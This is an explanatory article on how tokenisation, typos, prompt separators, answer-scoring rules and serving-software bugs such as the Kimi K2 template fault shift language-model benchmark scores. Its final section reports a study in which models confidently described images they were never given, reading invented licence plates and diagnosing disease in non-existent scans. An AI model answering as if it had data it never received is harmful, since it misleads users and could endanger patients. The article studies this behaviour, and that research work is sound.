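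The brackets may explain many of these cases more simply. In "[February]", no space comes before the word, so its token differs from the usual " February". A model that ignored the instruction, dropped the brackets and copied the word would produce a different token, which the experiment would count as a phantom edit. In a closer look at Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced one single token with another, and Ayoobi and colleagues point to pairs that differ only by a space.

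The blocking experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that can no longer copy a word has to write something else, whatever its reason for copying. A better control would be to ask the same models to copy the article without its brackets, and count how many words they output as different tokens. Cases like "unbelievable" are better evidence of confusion, because a missing space doesn't explain them. But only 19.7% of Gemma3-4B's phantom edits used more tokens than the original, and some of those only separated the space from the word.

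### What an average says about a single answer

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 87.3% to 81.2% when Zheng and colleagues divided the prompts into tokens at random. At least 6.1% of its answers therefore changed from right to wrong. The share may be higher, because any answers that changed from wrong to right would offset an equal number of new errors.

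Dividing the same prompt into different tokens can worsen a model's results or improve them. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2 7B many divisions of each of 164 programming problems and compared the results with repeated attempts at the normal prompt. The model failed more often on average with re-divided prompts, but on some problems it failed less often, and it solved a few that it had never solved from the normal prompt.

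Dividing a text differently can change the model's answer to a question even when the model has evidently extracted nearly everything it needs to reproduce the text. Jain and colleagues also showed the model a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical ones, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Its average surprise fell from about 2.5 to 0.06 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information), so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 8% to 94%.

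Among questions with similar numbers of tokens per word, Ghosh and Jyothi found that the odds of a right answer to a re-divided English question were about 30 times higher if the model had answered the canonical version correctly. In Basque, they were only nine times higher. Most English answers survive re-division, but a retained average of 93.4% doesn't guarantee any particular one. Someone running an open model can check an important answer by dividing the question into tokens in several ways and comparing the answers.

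### Recognising words and reading characters

Zheng and colleagues also looked for tasks on which a different division would help. They found four for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Alternative division | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| List words whose initials spell five given letters | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
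| Choose the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Threes from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

These gains count against tokenisation invariance as much as the losses in Hungarian do. Accuracy on sums almost doubled, even though the model and the digits were the same in both columns. A model can apparently handle oddly divided prose because it can still identify the words, but the answer to a sum depends on every digit and its place value.

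Even with every letter in its own token, more than a quarter of the counts were wrong. On CUTE, a benchmark of exercises with letters, words and sentences, all three models scored lower when the prompt was split into single characters. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.0% to 61.2%, Llama-3.1-8B from 68.0% to 52.7%, and OLMo-2-7B from 55.3% to 49.6%. CUTE also includes tasks that don't depend on letters, so performance on the letter tasks alone may have been better than these scores suggest. But splitting the whole prompt into characters clearly doesn't fix spelling problems in general.

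The misspelling test supports the same conclusion. Given words such as "farmer" as single-letter tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could usually repeat them but could hardly tell them from misspelt ones. It could identify a word without reliably checking its letters, which is enough to answer a question about farming but not to check a serial number or a password.

These experiments used fairly small open models, and larger ones may cope better. Users of closed models usually can't supply token IDs, but they can sometimes get better tokenisation by changing the text slightly, as with the commas added to numbers in GPT-3.5's sums.

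## Typos, look-alike letters and other scripts

Typos, missing accents, look-alike letters and changes of script alter a prompt's text as well as its tokens. Researchers can find out how much of the harm comes from the tokeniser by giving the same altered text to models that differ only in their tokenisers. Published models are unsuitable because they also differ in size, training text and many other ways. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models and wrote a benchmark of altered questions to test them.

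### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

All 14 models have the same architecture and mixture of training text, which is 40% English and 15% each of Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting its embeddings. Most of the tokenisers come from well-known models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Their vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5, which uses single bytes, to about 256,000.

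Training starts from random numbers, which can make one model slightly better than another by chance. To reduce this effect, Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and drew one random starting embedding for each entry. Each model then took the embeddings for its own tokens. If two vocabularies contain "doctor", their models start with the same embedding for it.

Giving every model the same amount of training is harder. All 14 trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a one-byte token covers much less text than a whole-word token. The ByT5 model trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the XGLM model on 477. Giving every model the same text would have required many more training steps for some than for others, which also affects performance. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this with four of the tokenisers, and the results hardly changed. The four did not include ByT5 or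 TokenMonster, whose models had trained on the least text and produced the most unusual results.

### Easy questions and how to measure the harm

The benchmark has 4,941 items. Most come from 40 questions such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated into the other four languages and then altered in ways that suit each language. Another 64 questions cover mathematics and science. Altıntaş and colleagues kept the questions easy, because altering a question cannot lower a model's score if the model already gets the original wrong. They included only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly.

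They measure harm as a relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions) ÷ accuracy on originals

A model that falls from 95% to 76% has a drop of 20%. Guessing among four answers scores 25%, so a model that falls from 95% to that level has a drop of 74%. A negative drop means the model did better on the altered text.

The table gives the average drop for several kinds of change. The names in it refer to tokenisers, so "GPT-4o" means the small TokSuite model that uses GPT-4o's tokeniser.

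| Change | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic look-alikes in English | 11% | Phi-3, XGLM: 3% | Aya: 28% |
| English misspellings | 14% | ByT5: 6% | Tekken: 24% |
| English typing errors, such as "doctro" | 15% | Llama 3.2, TokenMonster: 8% | GPT-4o: 24% |
| Turkish typed on an English keyboard ("s" for "ş") | 16% | TokenMonster: −4% | GPT-2: 30% |
| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation | 22% | mBERT: 14% | XGLM: 29% |
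| Optional vowel marks added to Farsi | 41% | TokenMonster: 21% | Llama 3.2: 60% |
| Unicode styling, such as "Ⓟⓨⓣⓗⓞⓝ" | 53% | XGLM: 11% | Comma, mBERT: 61% |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 60% | ByT5: 46% | GPT-2, GPT-4o: 67% |

With 40 questions per language, small differences between tokenisers mean little. Three models with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser but different random starting values had overall drops of 24%, 26% and 27%. The differences between kinds of changes to the text are much larger. Ordinary English typos did modest harm, whereas unfamiliar scripts and decorative letters brought many models close to guessing. As with re-divided text, the harm was greater in other languages than in English. Typos, scanning errors and similar noise caused an average drop of 21% in the other four languages and 15% in English.

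One of the 40 questions reads "Dr Smith is a doctor. Occupation of Dr Smith is". Swapping the last two letters of "doctor" changes its tokens as follows:

| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct · ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do · ct · ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc · tro |
| ByT5 | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |

For the first three tokenisers, the typo removes the token that the model has learned to associate with medicine and puts unrelated fragments in its place. ByT5 still produces the same six tokens, with two swapped.

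The way a tokeniser splits the text can't explain every failure, though. In one science item, the models had to recognise that a cubic metre measures volume. All 14 succeeded when the unit was written `m^3`, eight succeeded with the LaTeX form `$m^3$`, and only two, those with the Qwen-3 and TokenMonster tokenisers, succeeded with `$m^{3}$`. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits this last version as Qwen-3's does, into `$m`, `^{`, `3` and `}$`, but its model failed. XGLM's tokeniser keeps `m`, `^` and `3` as separate tokens in all three versions, and its model also failed with `$m^{3}$`. This is only one item, so chance may have decided some of the results.

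### Why TokenMonster and ByT5 lost so little

TokenMonster had the smallest overall drop, at 17%. Four tokenisers, including ByT5, had drops of 22%, and Tekken had the largest, at 27%. TokenMonster's result is surprising because its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it does well because it represents words consistently, for example by treating "hello" the same with or without a space in front. It also splits an accented letter into a plain letter and a mark, which may be why its model had no drop on Turkish written without accents.

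ByT5's advantage is narrower than the "doctro" example suggests. Its drop for English misspellings was less than half the average, but its drop for typing errors was 17%, slightly worse than the average of 15%. Bytes don't help with decorative letters either. A circled "p" looks like an ordinary "p" to a person but has completely different bytes, and ByT5's drop for Unicode styling was exactly average.

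The relative drop also favours models that start from a lower score. TokenMonster's model answered 76% of the original questions correctly, compared with an average of 84%. Reducing each model's original score by its overall drop gives an estimate of its accuracy on altered questions, though a rough one because the two averages weight the categories differently. The estimate is 63% for TokenMonster, 62% for ByT5 and 64% for Llama 3.2, and all 14 models fall between 62% and 67%. TokenMonster's model therefore lost less than the others but probably didn't answer more altered questions correctly. It also did poorly on other tasks. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), which retests the TokSuite models, it scored 69.7% on English analogies, while 12 of the other 13 scored between 75% and 82%.

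XGLM has the highest estimate because its tokeniser converts decorative characters to plain ones before dividing text into tokens, using a standard procedure called NFKC normalisation. XGLM's drop for Unicode styling was 11%, compared with at least 51% for every other tokeniser. Developers can apply the same procedure to text before sending it to any model. However, it discards some information, such as when it turns "m²" into "m2". It also doesn't convert Cyrillic look-alikes, because Unicode treats them as separate letters.

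### Larger models and longer training

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser at 300 million and 7 billion parameters. The overall drop was 26% for both the 300-million and 1-billion-parameter models and 22% for the largest. They conclude that tokeniser design matters more to robustness than size or training does, but the larger models handled noise clearly better. Noise in English caused a drop of 20% in the smallest model, 15% in the middle one and 9% in the largest, while the drop from Unicode styling stayed near 60%.

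Published models that use the same tokenisers as the TokSuite models provide a further check. One of them, Gemma-2-2B, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as the TokSuite models.

| Change | TokSuite, Gemma 2 tokeniser | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | TokSuite, Qwen-3 tokeniser | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in English | 16% | 2% | 1% | 16% | −3% |
| Noise in other languages | 25% | 20% | 12% | 23% | 14% |
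| Added accents and vowel marks | 42% | 40% | 31% | 42% | 32% |
| LaTeX | 22% | 16% | 16% | 26% | −1% |
| Unicode styling | 57% | 37% | 34% | 57% | 30% |

These models differ from TokSuite's in both the content and the amount of their training text. But better-trained models with the same tokeniser made almost no errors due to English typos on these questions, so the tokeniser is unlikely to have caused most of the harm that such typos did to the small models. Rarer kinds of change still caused large drops, probably because even very large training sets contain few examples of them. TokSuite's figures for English typos are therefore a poor guide to the models people use, but its ranking of the kinds of change is probably a better one.

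### Current models on damaged text

Typos do more harm in longer and harder questions. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten, either by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. They did this on four benchmarks, which covered reading comprehension, practical common sense, text completion and arithmetic word problems.

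| Model | Original text | Wrong key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

A strong model lost 5 to 15 points to errors that would not confuse most readers. Thinking mode did not reduce the loss and may have increased it. But the figures for the OpenAI models come from only 100 questions per benchmark, so chance could explain part of the difference between the two modes.

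Some of the arithmetic errors occur because the typo changes the problem. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the correct answer changes too, and a model that reads the new number correctly gets no credit. Among arithmetic problems that four smaller models had originally solved, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. In a separate test, damaging the relevant sentences lowered scores by 21 points, while equal damage to an irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5.

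Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the harm to unfamiliar fragments, which disturb both what the model reads and how it distributes its attention. Tao, Friedland and Kong reached a related conclusion in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026). Very different models got worse at nearly the same rate when words were missing, but at different rates when single characters were wrong, because one wrong character makes the tokeniser re-divide the whole word. Zhu and colleagues' most direct test gives their explanation weaker support. They compared typos with harmless extra words that added the same number of tokens. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with the extra words, 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

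Trying to correct the text first can also make results worse. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote damaged passages before answering questions about them, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it changed facts that the questions depended on. A spell-checker recovered some of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos but made results worse for swapped letters.

The damage also depends on how realistic the typos are. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates typing slips on each language's keyboard layout, and finds noticeable losses in both small and large models. Typos seem to do less harm when the task is classifying short messages. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), typos and mixed noise lowered the accuracy of Jev 1.13, a model that chooses among fixed decisions, by between 0.7 and 2.2 points on average, and removing accents had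 no measurable effect. But operators often accept such a model's decision only if its stated confidence is above some threshold. Thresholds that met a 95% target on clean messages missed it on noisy ones, so even a small fall in accuracy can undermine this safeguard.

The evidence on other scripts is mixed. *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of similar Arabic and Hebrew words. The model scored about 80% on both of the paper's tasks in the original scripts. On one task, its score fell by 45.9 points when software added vowel marks and by 54.7 points when software converted the text to Latin letters. On the other, it fell by 1.8 and 20.1 points. The largest drop left the model at about 25%, below the one-third expected from guessing. It may have favoured a wrong option or given unusable answers, so the score doesn't show that it understood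 nothing. Other studies found that models can read Latinised text. Llama-3-8B translated Latinised Russian fairly well and Latinised Hindi less well in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), and Gemini was good at converting Latinised Tunisian Arabic to Arabic script in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025).

Scanned documents add errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image of a page into text. Zhu and colleagues added simulated OCR errors to up to a fifth of the words in 100 arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by at most four points. They think the resulting fragments were more familiar to the model than those from swapped letters. Errors in real scans can do more harm. In an example from *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), the software read the date 7/6/2016 on a receipt as "7/0z018",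 and Qwen2.5-7B reported it as 7/02/2018. A person checking the records would have noticed the garbled date, but the model replaced it with one that looks normal.

Stronger models are better at correcting scanned text. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max made the scanned text of historical newspapers more accurate. Qwen3 32B often added text of its own, and in one OCR program's output it raised the share of wrong characters from 3.66% to 4.80%. Names, dates and amounts still need checking against the image, because it may be impossible to infer them from the surrounding text.

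### Models that read bytes

The most direct remedy is to let models read bytes, so that a typo changes only a byte or two. The main drawback is that a text has at least four times as many bytes as ordinary tokens, and the model has to process each one.

Recent designs reduce the computing needed by grouping bytes inside the model. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design. A small network reads the bytes and divides them into groups called patches. A large network, which does most of the computing, then processes one list of numbers per patch, much as an ordinary model processes tokens. Another small network turns the result back into bytes, one at a time. Minixhofer and colleagues built Bolmo by converting existing models, including Olmo 3 7B, with less than 1% of the usual training. The 7-billion-parameter version was much better than Olmo 3 at tasks about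 characters and somewhat better at coding. It also scored 16.5 points higher on science and mathematics than BLT 7B, an earlier byte model trained from scratch.

Robustness did not improve in the same way. When Altıntaş and colleagues ran their English questions on Bolmo-7B, noise caused a drop of 11% and spelling and grammar mistakes a drop of 14%, compared with 7% and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, which uses ordinary tokens. They point out that learning where to divide bytes is a form of tokenisation and may have the same weaknesses. Bolmo's design may also contribute, because it adds to each byte the old model's embedding for the longest token that ends there, so a typo in "doctor" still removes the embedding for the whole word.

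Comparisons between models trained for the purpose are more favourable to bytes. A byte model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on text in capital letters, compared with 29.6% for a Llama 3.2 model, in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026). *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compares models with 7 billion parameters on programming problems:

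| Model | Original prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Trained mostly on tokens, reads bytes in use | 32.9% | 19.1% |

The plain byte model handled altered prompts better but was worse on clean ones. The mixed method avoided this trade-off, and most of its advantage was on prompts with changed spaces and indentation. Its accuracy still fell by more than 40% when the prompts were altered.

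According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still used ordinary tokens at the end of 2025. Developers who keep these tokens can train models on deliberately damaged text. Tao and colleagues report that this makes models more robust to the kind of noise they were trained on, so the damaged examples need to resemble the errors users make.

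## When the test prompt or the serving software feeds the model badly

Benchmark software builds a prompt, passes its tokens to a model and extracts an answer from the output. It can mis-tokenise the input even when the question is clean, and the model then scores lower than it should. The software that runs a model for ordinary users can have the same fault.

### The space before the answer letter

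Multiple-choice tests often end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token. If the prompt stops at the colon, the candidates are tokens that include the space, such as " D" (number 423 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary), but if it ends with a space, they are tokens such as "D" (number 35). The text reads the same either way, and published studies use both methods.

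The model might match "D" to the list of options more easily, because the same token appears there. But a tokeniser turns "Answer: D" into a sequence ending in " D", so that is the form in the model's training data. A prompt that ends in a bare space has the same problem as the unfinished proverb about the kingdom of the blind.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on 15 open models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU, all 15 scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of them were statistically significant. They were large enough to change which model came first:

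| Model | Separate space, then "D" | " D" as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |

The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The detailed results show its score rising from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the paper's text reports the gain on HellaSwag, a test of text completion.

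The space also affected how reliable the models' stated probabilities were. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap fell from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7 when the space was part of the letter's token.

When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before answering, the difference in accuracy shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. The model had already worked out its answer in its reasoning, and the space affected only the last step.

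### The separator between examples

Many tests show the model worked examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators between the examples (a newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols), keeping the examples and questions the same. The table gives accuracy on MMLU for the chat versions of five models.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Difference in points |
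|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% ("&") | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% ("!") | 40.1% ("$") | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% ("!") | 30.8% ("?") | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% ("!") | 64.2% (")") | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% ("@") | 33.0% ("?") | 45.6 |

(The paper's summary gives 23.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, because it overlooks the score with "$".)

The separator can also change how models rank. Qwen2.5-7B beats Gemma-2-9B by 65.0% to 60.2% when the separator is "!", but loses by 41.5% to 49.2% when it is "#". Su and colleagues say that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their full results support this only if each model can have a different separator, because Llama-3.1-8B never comes first when the three smaller models share one.

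One of the two remedies tested was to state the separator at the start of the prompt. This raised average scores on MMLU by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.9 for each Llama model, but the gap between the best and worst separators hardly changed for the Llama models (17.5 points for the smaller one and 16.5 for the larger). On a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B's average nearly doubled, from 29.9% to 57.8%, while the gap grew from 29 to 46 points. The instruction therefore improves the typical score, but the choice of separator still matters.

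The other remedy, training a small Llama model on text with varied separators, brought no consistent benefit. However, the same model trained on ordinary text already scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with every separator, so there was almost no sensitivity to remove. For users, the simplest advice from this study is to separate examples with newlines, which worked well for most of the models.

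A new separator changes the text as well as the tokens, so these results don't show that tokenisation is the cause. To find an explanation, Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look up an entry in a list. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. With newlines instead of spaces, their measure of attention to the correct entry was 25% higher, which suggests that separators can affect how a model reads the prompt.

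### How much of the sensitivity comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models are much less sensitive to prompts than such results suggest. They tested seven models with 12 wordings of each prompt and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options or extracted an answer by fixed rules. In the other, a second language model read the whole reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

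On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between rankings under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

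Rigid scoring can fail in simple ways. If a prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", the model's first token should be "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D there are poor evidence of its choice. On questions about stories, a scorer that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". Careful rules can avoid such errors. On mathematics problems, rules that recognised equivalent formulas produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

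In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) isolated the scoring step by running three answer-extraction rules on the same saved Qwen3-8B answers to 1,319 arithmetic problems. Measured accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched more loosely for phrases and equals signs.

A poor test prompt can explain much of the effect of separators. Su and colleagues put the examples and question in the user's message, so the answer letter had to be the first token of the model's reply. Llama-3.1-8B's chat version scored at most 52.0% in that setup, but at least 67.3% in *Mind the Gap*, where the reply already began with "Answer:" and there were no examples. The first setup evidently lowered its scores with every separator. For GPT-4o, Su and colleagues had to extract the letter from written replies, and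 their first extraction rule failed. GPT-4o's score of 33.0% with "?" may therefore be too low, if their second rule also missed correct answers. Nobody has rescored those replies with a judge, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Rigid scoring also explains why the space before the letter matters less after written reasoning, and it may explain why GPT-5.4 scored below chance on some Latinised Arabic and Hebrew words. It can't explain a count of two r's in "cranberry", or GPT-3.5's errors in the fourth digit of a sum, because those answers are wrong however they are scored. It also can't explain the repairs to glitch tokens, because the scoring was the same before and after.

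As with re-divided text, individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues take as support for their view. For the other 27%, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that share was 48%. Gemma-2-9B may have been guessing on many of those, and a guess can easily change with the wording.

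### How Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template, a small program supplied with the model, adds special tokens that mark where each message begins and who wrote it. The serving software, which runs the model, has to apply this template exactly as the developers did in training.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The test was Moonshot's own set of 4,000 requests, many of which required a tool call, a structured message that asks other software to run a search or some other function. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends the same requests to another company's service and compares the results with those from Moonshot's.

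| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid tool calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

(The article's text gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, while its table gives 1,007.)

The main fault was that the prompt stopped after the user's message, without the special tokens that should open the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds these tokens only if the engine passes a setting called `add_generation_prompt`. For security, vLLM passed only settings that the template function listed by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a general slot for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Without the tokens, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of producing a tool call.

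The engineer found the cause by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished prompt directly to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, although the model was the same. The Kimi team then changed the function to list the setting by name.

A second fault corrupted the conversation history. When an earlier message contained a tool call but no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template was written for plain text and printed the list unchanged, so the model received `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` where the original chat had no text.

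A third fault was in how vLLM parsed Kimi's output. Kimi's format for a call to a search tool is `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, particularly after a conversation that included names in another format. vLLM found the tool's name by splitting the text at the full stop and taking the second part. `search:2` has no full stop, so vLLM raised an error and discarded the call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting the names in the history before the model receives them.

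These fixes raised the number of valid calls more than fourfold without changing the model's weights. The article doesn't give separate counts for each fix, so the experiment with the finished prompt is the best evidence that the missing tokens caused most of the failures.

The 318 remaining errors included calls to tools that were unavailable in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a filter that blocks any token leading to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no such filter, so Moonshot's perfect record is a result of the model and the filter together.

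Nothing warned users about the original fault. In 3,705 of the 4,000 requests, the model stopped as it does after an ordinary reply. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports a similar problem with a later model, Kimi K2.5, in which the word "none" ended up in the prompt and confused the model. The company advises anyone who runs an open model to compare the published template with the output of the developer's own service.

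Moonshot has since expanded its checks and now offers six tests, which cover settings, images, long outputs, tool calls and programming. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many odd benchmark results came from wrong settings for choosing tokens, but that the company also found widespread differences between its own service and others. Moonshot sells access to its models and so benefits if competitors' services look unreliable, but the vLLM investigation shows that at least one such difference was real.

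According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot replaced the usual template for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with a program that builds the token sequence directly instead of first writing out the whole conversation as text. The program treats anything a user or tool supplies as ordinary content, so text that looks like a special marker can't become one.

### One extra token

A much smaller fault can also change a score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five inference engines and a reference program, applying the chat templates themselves so that every engine would receive the same prompt. One engine, Ollama, still added a start-of-text token, apparently duplicating one from the template.

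Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.3% on arithmetic problems with Ollama and 84.2% with the reference program. Removing the extra start token raised its score by 8.3 points, which accounts for most of the 9.9-point gap. Qwen3 4B, whose template has no start token, was unaffected.

The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek model. Part of it came from the extra token, but Ollama also penalised the model for repeating tokens, which hurts calculations that reuse the same numbers. Turning off this penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. Even after Pape and colleagues matched the prompts and settings, small rounding differences between engines changed some answers. A model's score on 198 science questions could move by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions.

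*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from prompt handling alone. The researchers ran three small models directly and through LangChain, a popular programming toolkit, with the same weights and engine. Llama-3.2-1B's results changed by an average of 4.9 points across 14 measures, while Gemma-3-1B's changed by only 0.2. A successful test of the software with one model is therefore poor evidence that it will handle another correctly.

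### What a published score needs to specify

To know exactly what the model received, readers need the versions of the model, tokeniser and chat template, and the full prompt with its spaces, separators and special tokens. The most reliable record is the list of token IDs for a few complete prompts, because two prompts that look identical on the page can contain different tokens.

The report should also name the inference engine and its version, the settings for choosing tokens, and the maximum length of a reply. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on arithmetic problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, and 0.08% with a limit of eight, which cut off every reply. The report should also give the rule for extracting answers and, if possible, the replies, so that others can score them again.

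Researchers often leave some of these details out of their papers. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 papers whose authors had run language models themselves. Only 36% of the 2,257 published without code named the inference engine.

Complete reporting makes a score repeatable, but the score still applies to only one way of feeding the model, and the best way isn't always obvious. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) left out the chat template because it lowered accuracy on mathematics questions for all six models tested. That may be reasonable in a study of what the models can do, but people who use them as chatbots get the template every time. Claims about a chatbot should therefore rest on tests with the template and software its users get. For claims about the model itself, researchers should test several reasonable formats and report the range as well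 as the average.

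## Answers about data that was never supplied

Serving software can garble a prompt, as vLLM did with Kimi K2. It can also lose part of the input, such as an image that fails to upload. The model should then say that the data is missing. Models sometimes do this, but they often answer as if they had the data.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports on a 2026 Stanford University study that measured this problem with images. The researchers wrote 200 questions, called Phantom-0, with ten in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any image. They used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. They call an answer that did neither a mirage. On average, over 60%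 of the answers were mirages.

Many of the answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked which object in the sky a picture showed, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and mentioned its rings, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and described an ice cap, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon.

The scoring rule may make the rate slightly too high, because an answer from general knowledge counts as a mirage even if it describes nothing visual. The researchers reduced this problem by adding "Answer based on the image" to questions that also make sense without a picture.

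The wording of the prompt had a large effect. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt told the model to rely on the visual evidence, as test prompts often do. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than when a program called them directly, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" made mirages common in both. An app that adds such a line before checking that the upload worked could make mirages more likely.

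The researchers used that line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, with 200 attempts for each kind. The model often answered "Normal", but it diagnosed disease more often, including heart attacks and skin cancer, so an invented answer can be harmful. The researchers told the model that there was an attachment and demanded a final diagnosis, so these results don't show how often a failed upload leads to a false diagnosis in practice.

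### How much of a test score comes from the questions alone

The Stanford researchers also gave four models the questions from six established tests without the images or videos. They calculated a mirage score for each model and test:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

The average mirage score was 70% to 80%, but this includes lucky guesses, so images may contribute more than the 20% to 30% of a model's performance that it suggests. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70% with the scans and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, even though it used no information from the questions when guessing.

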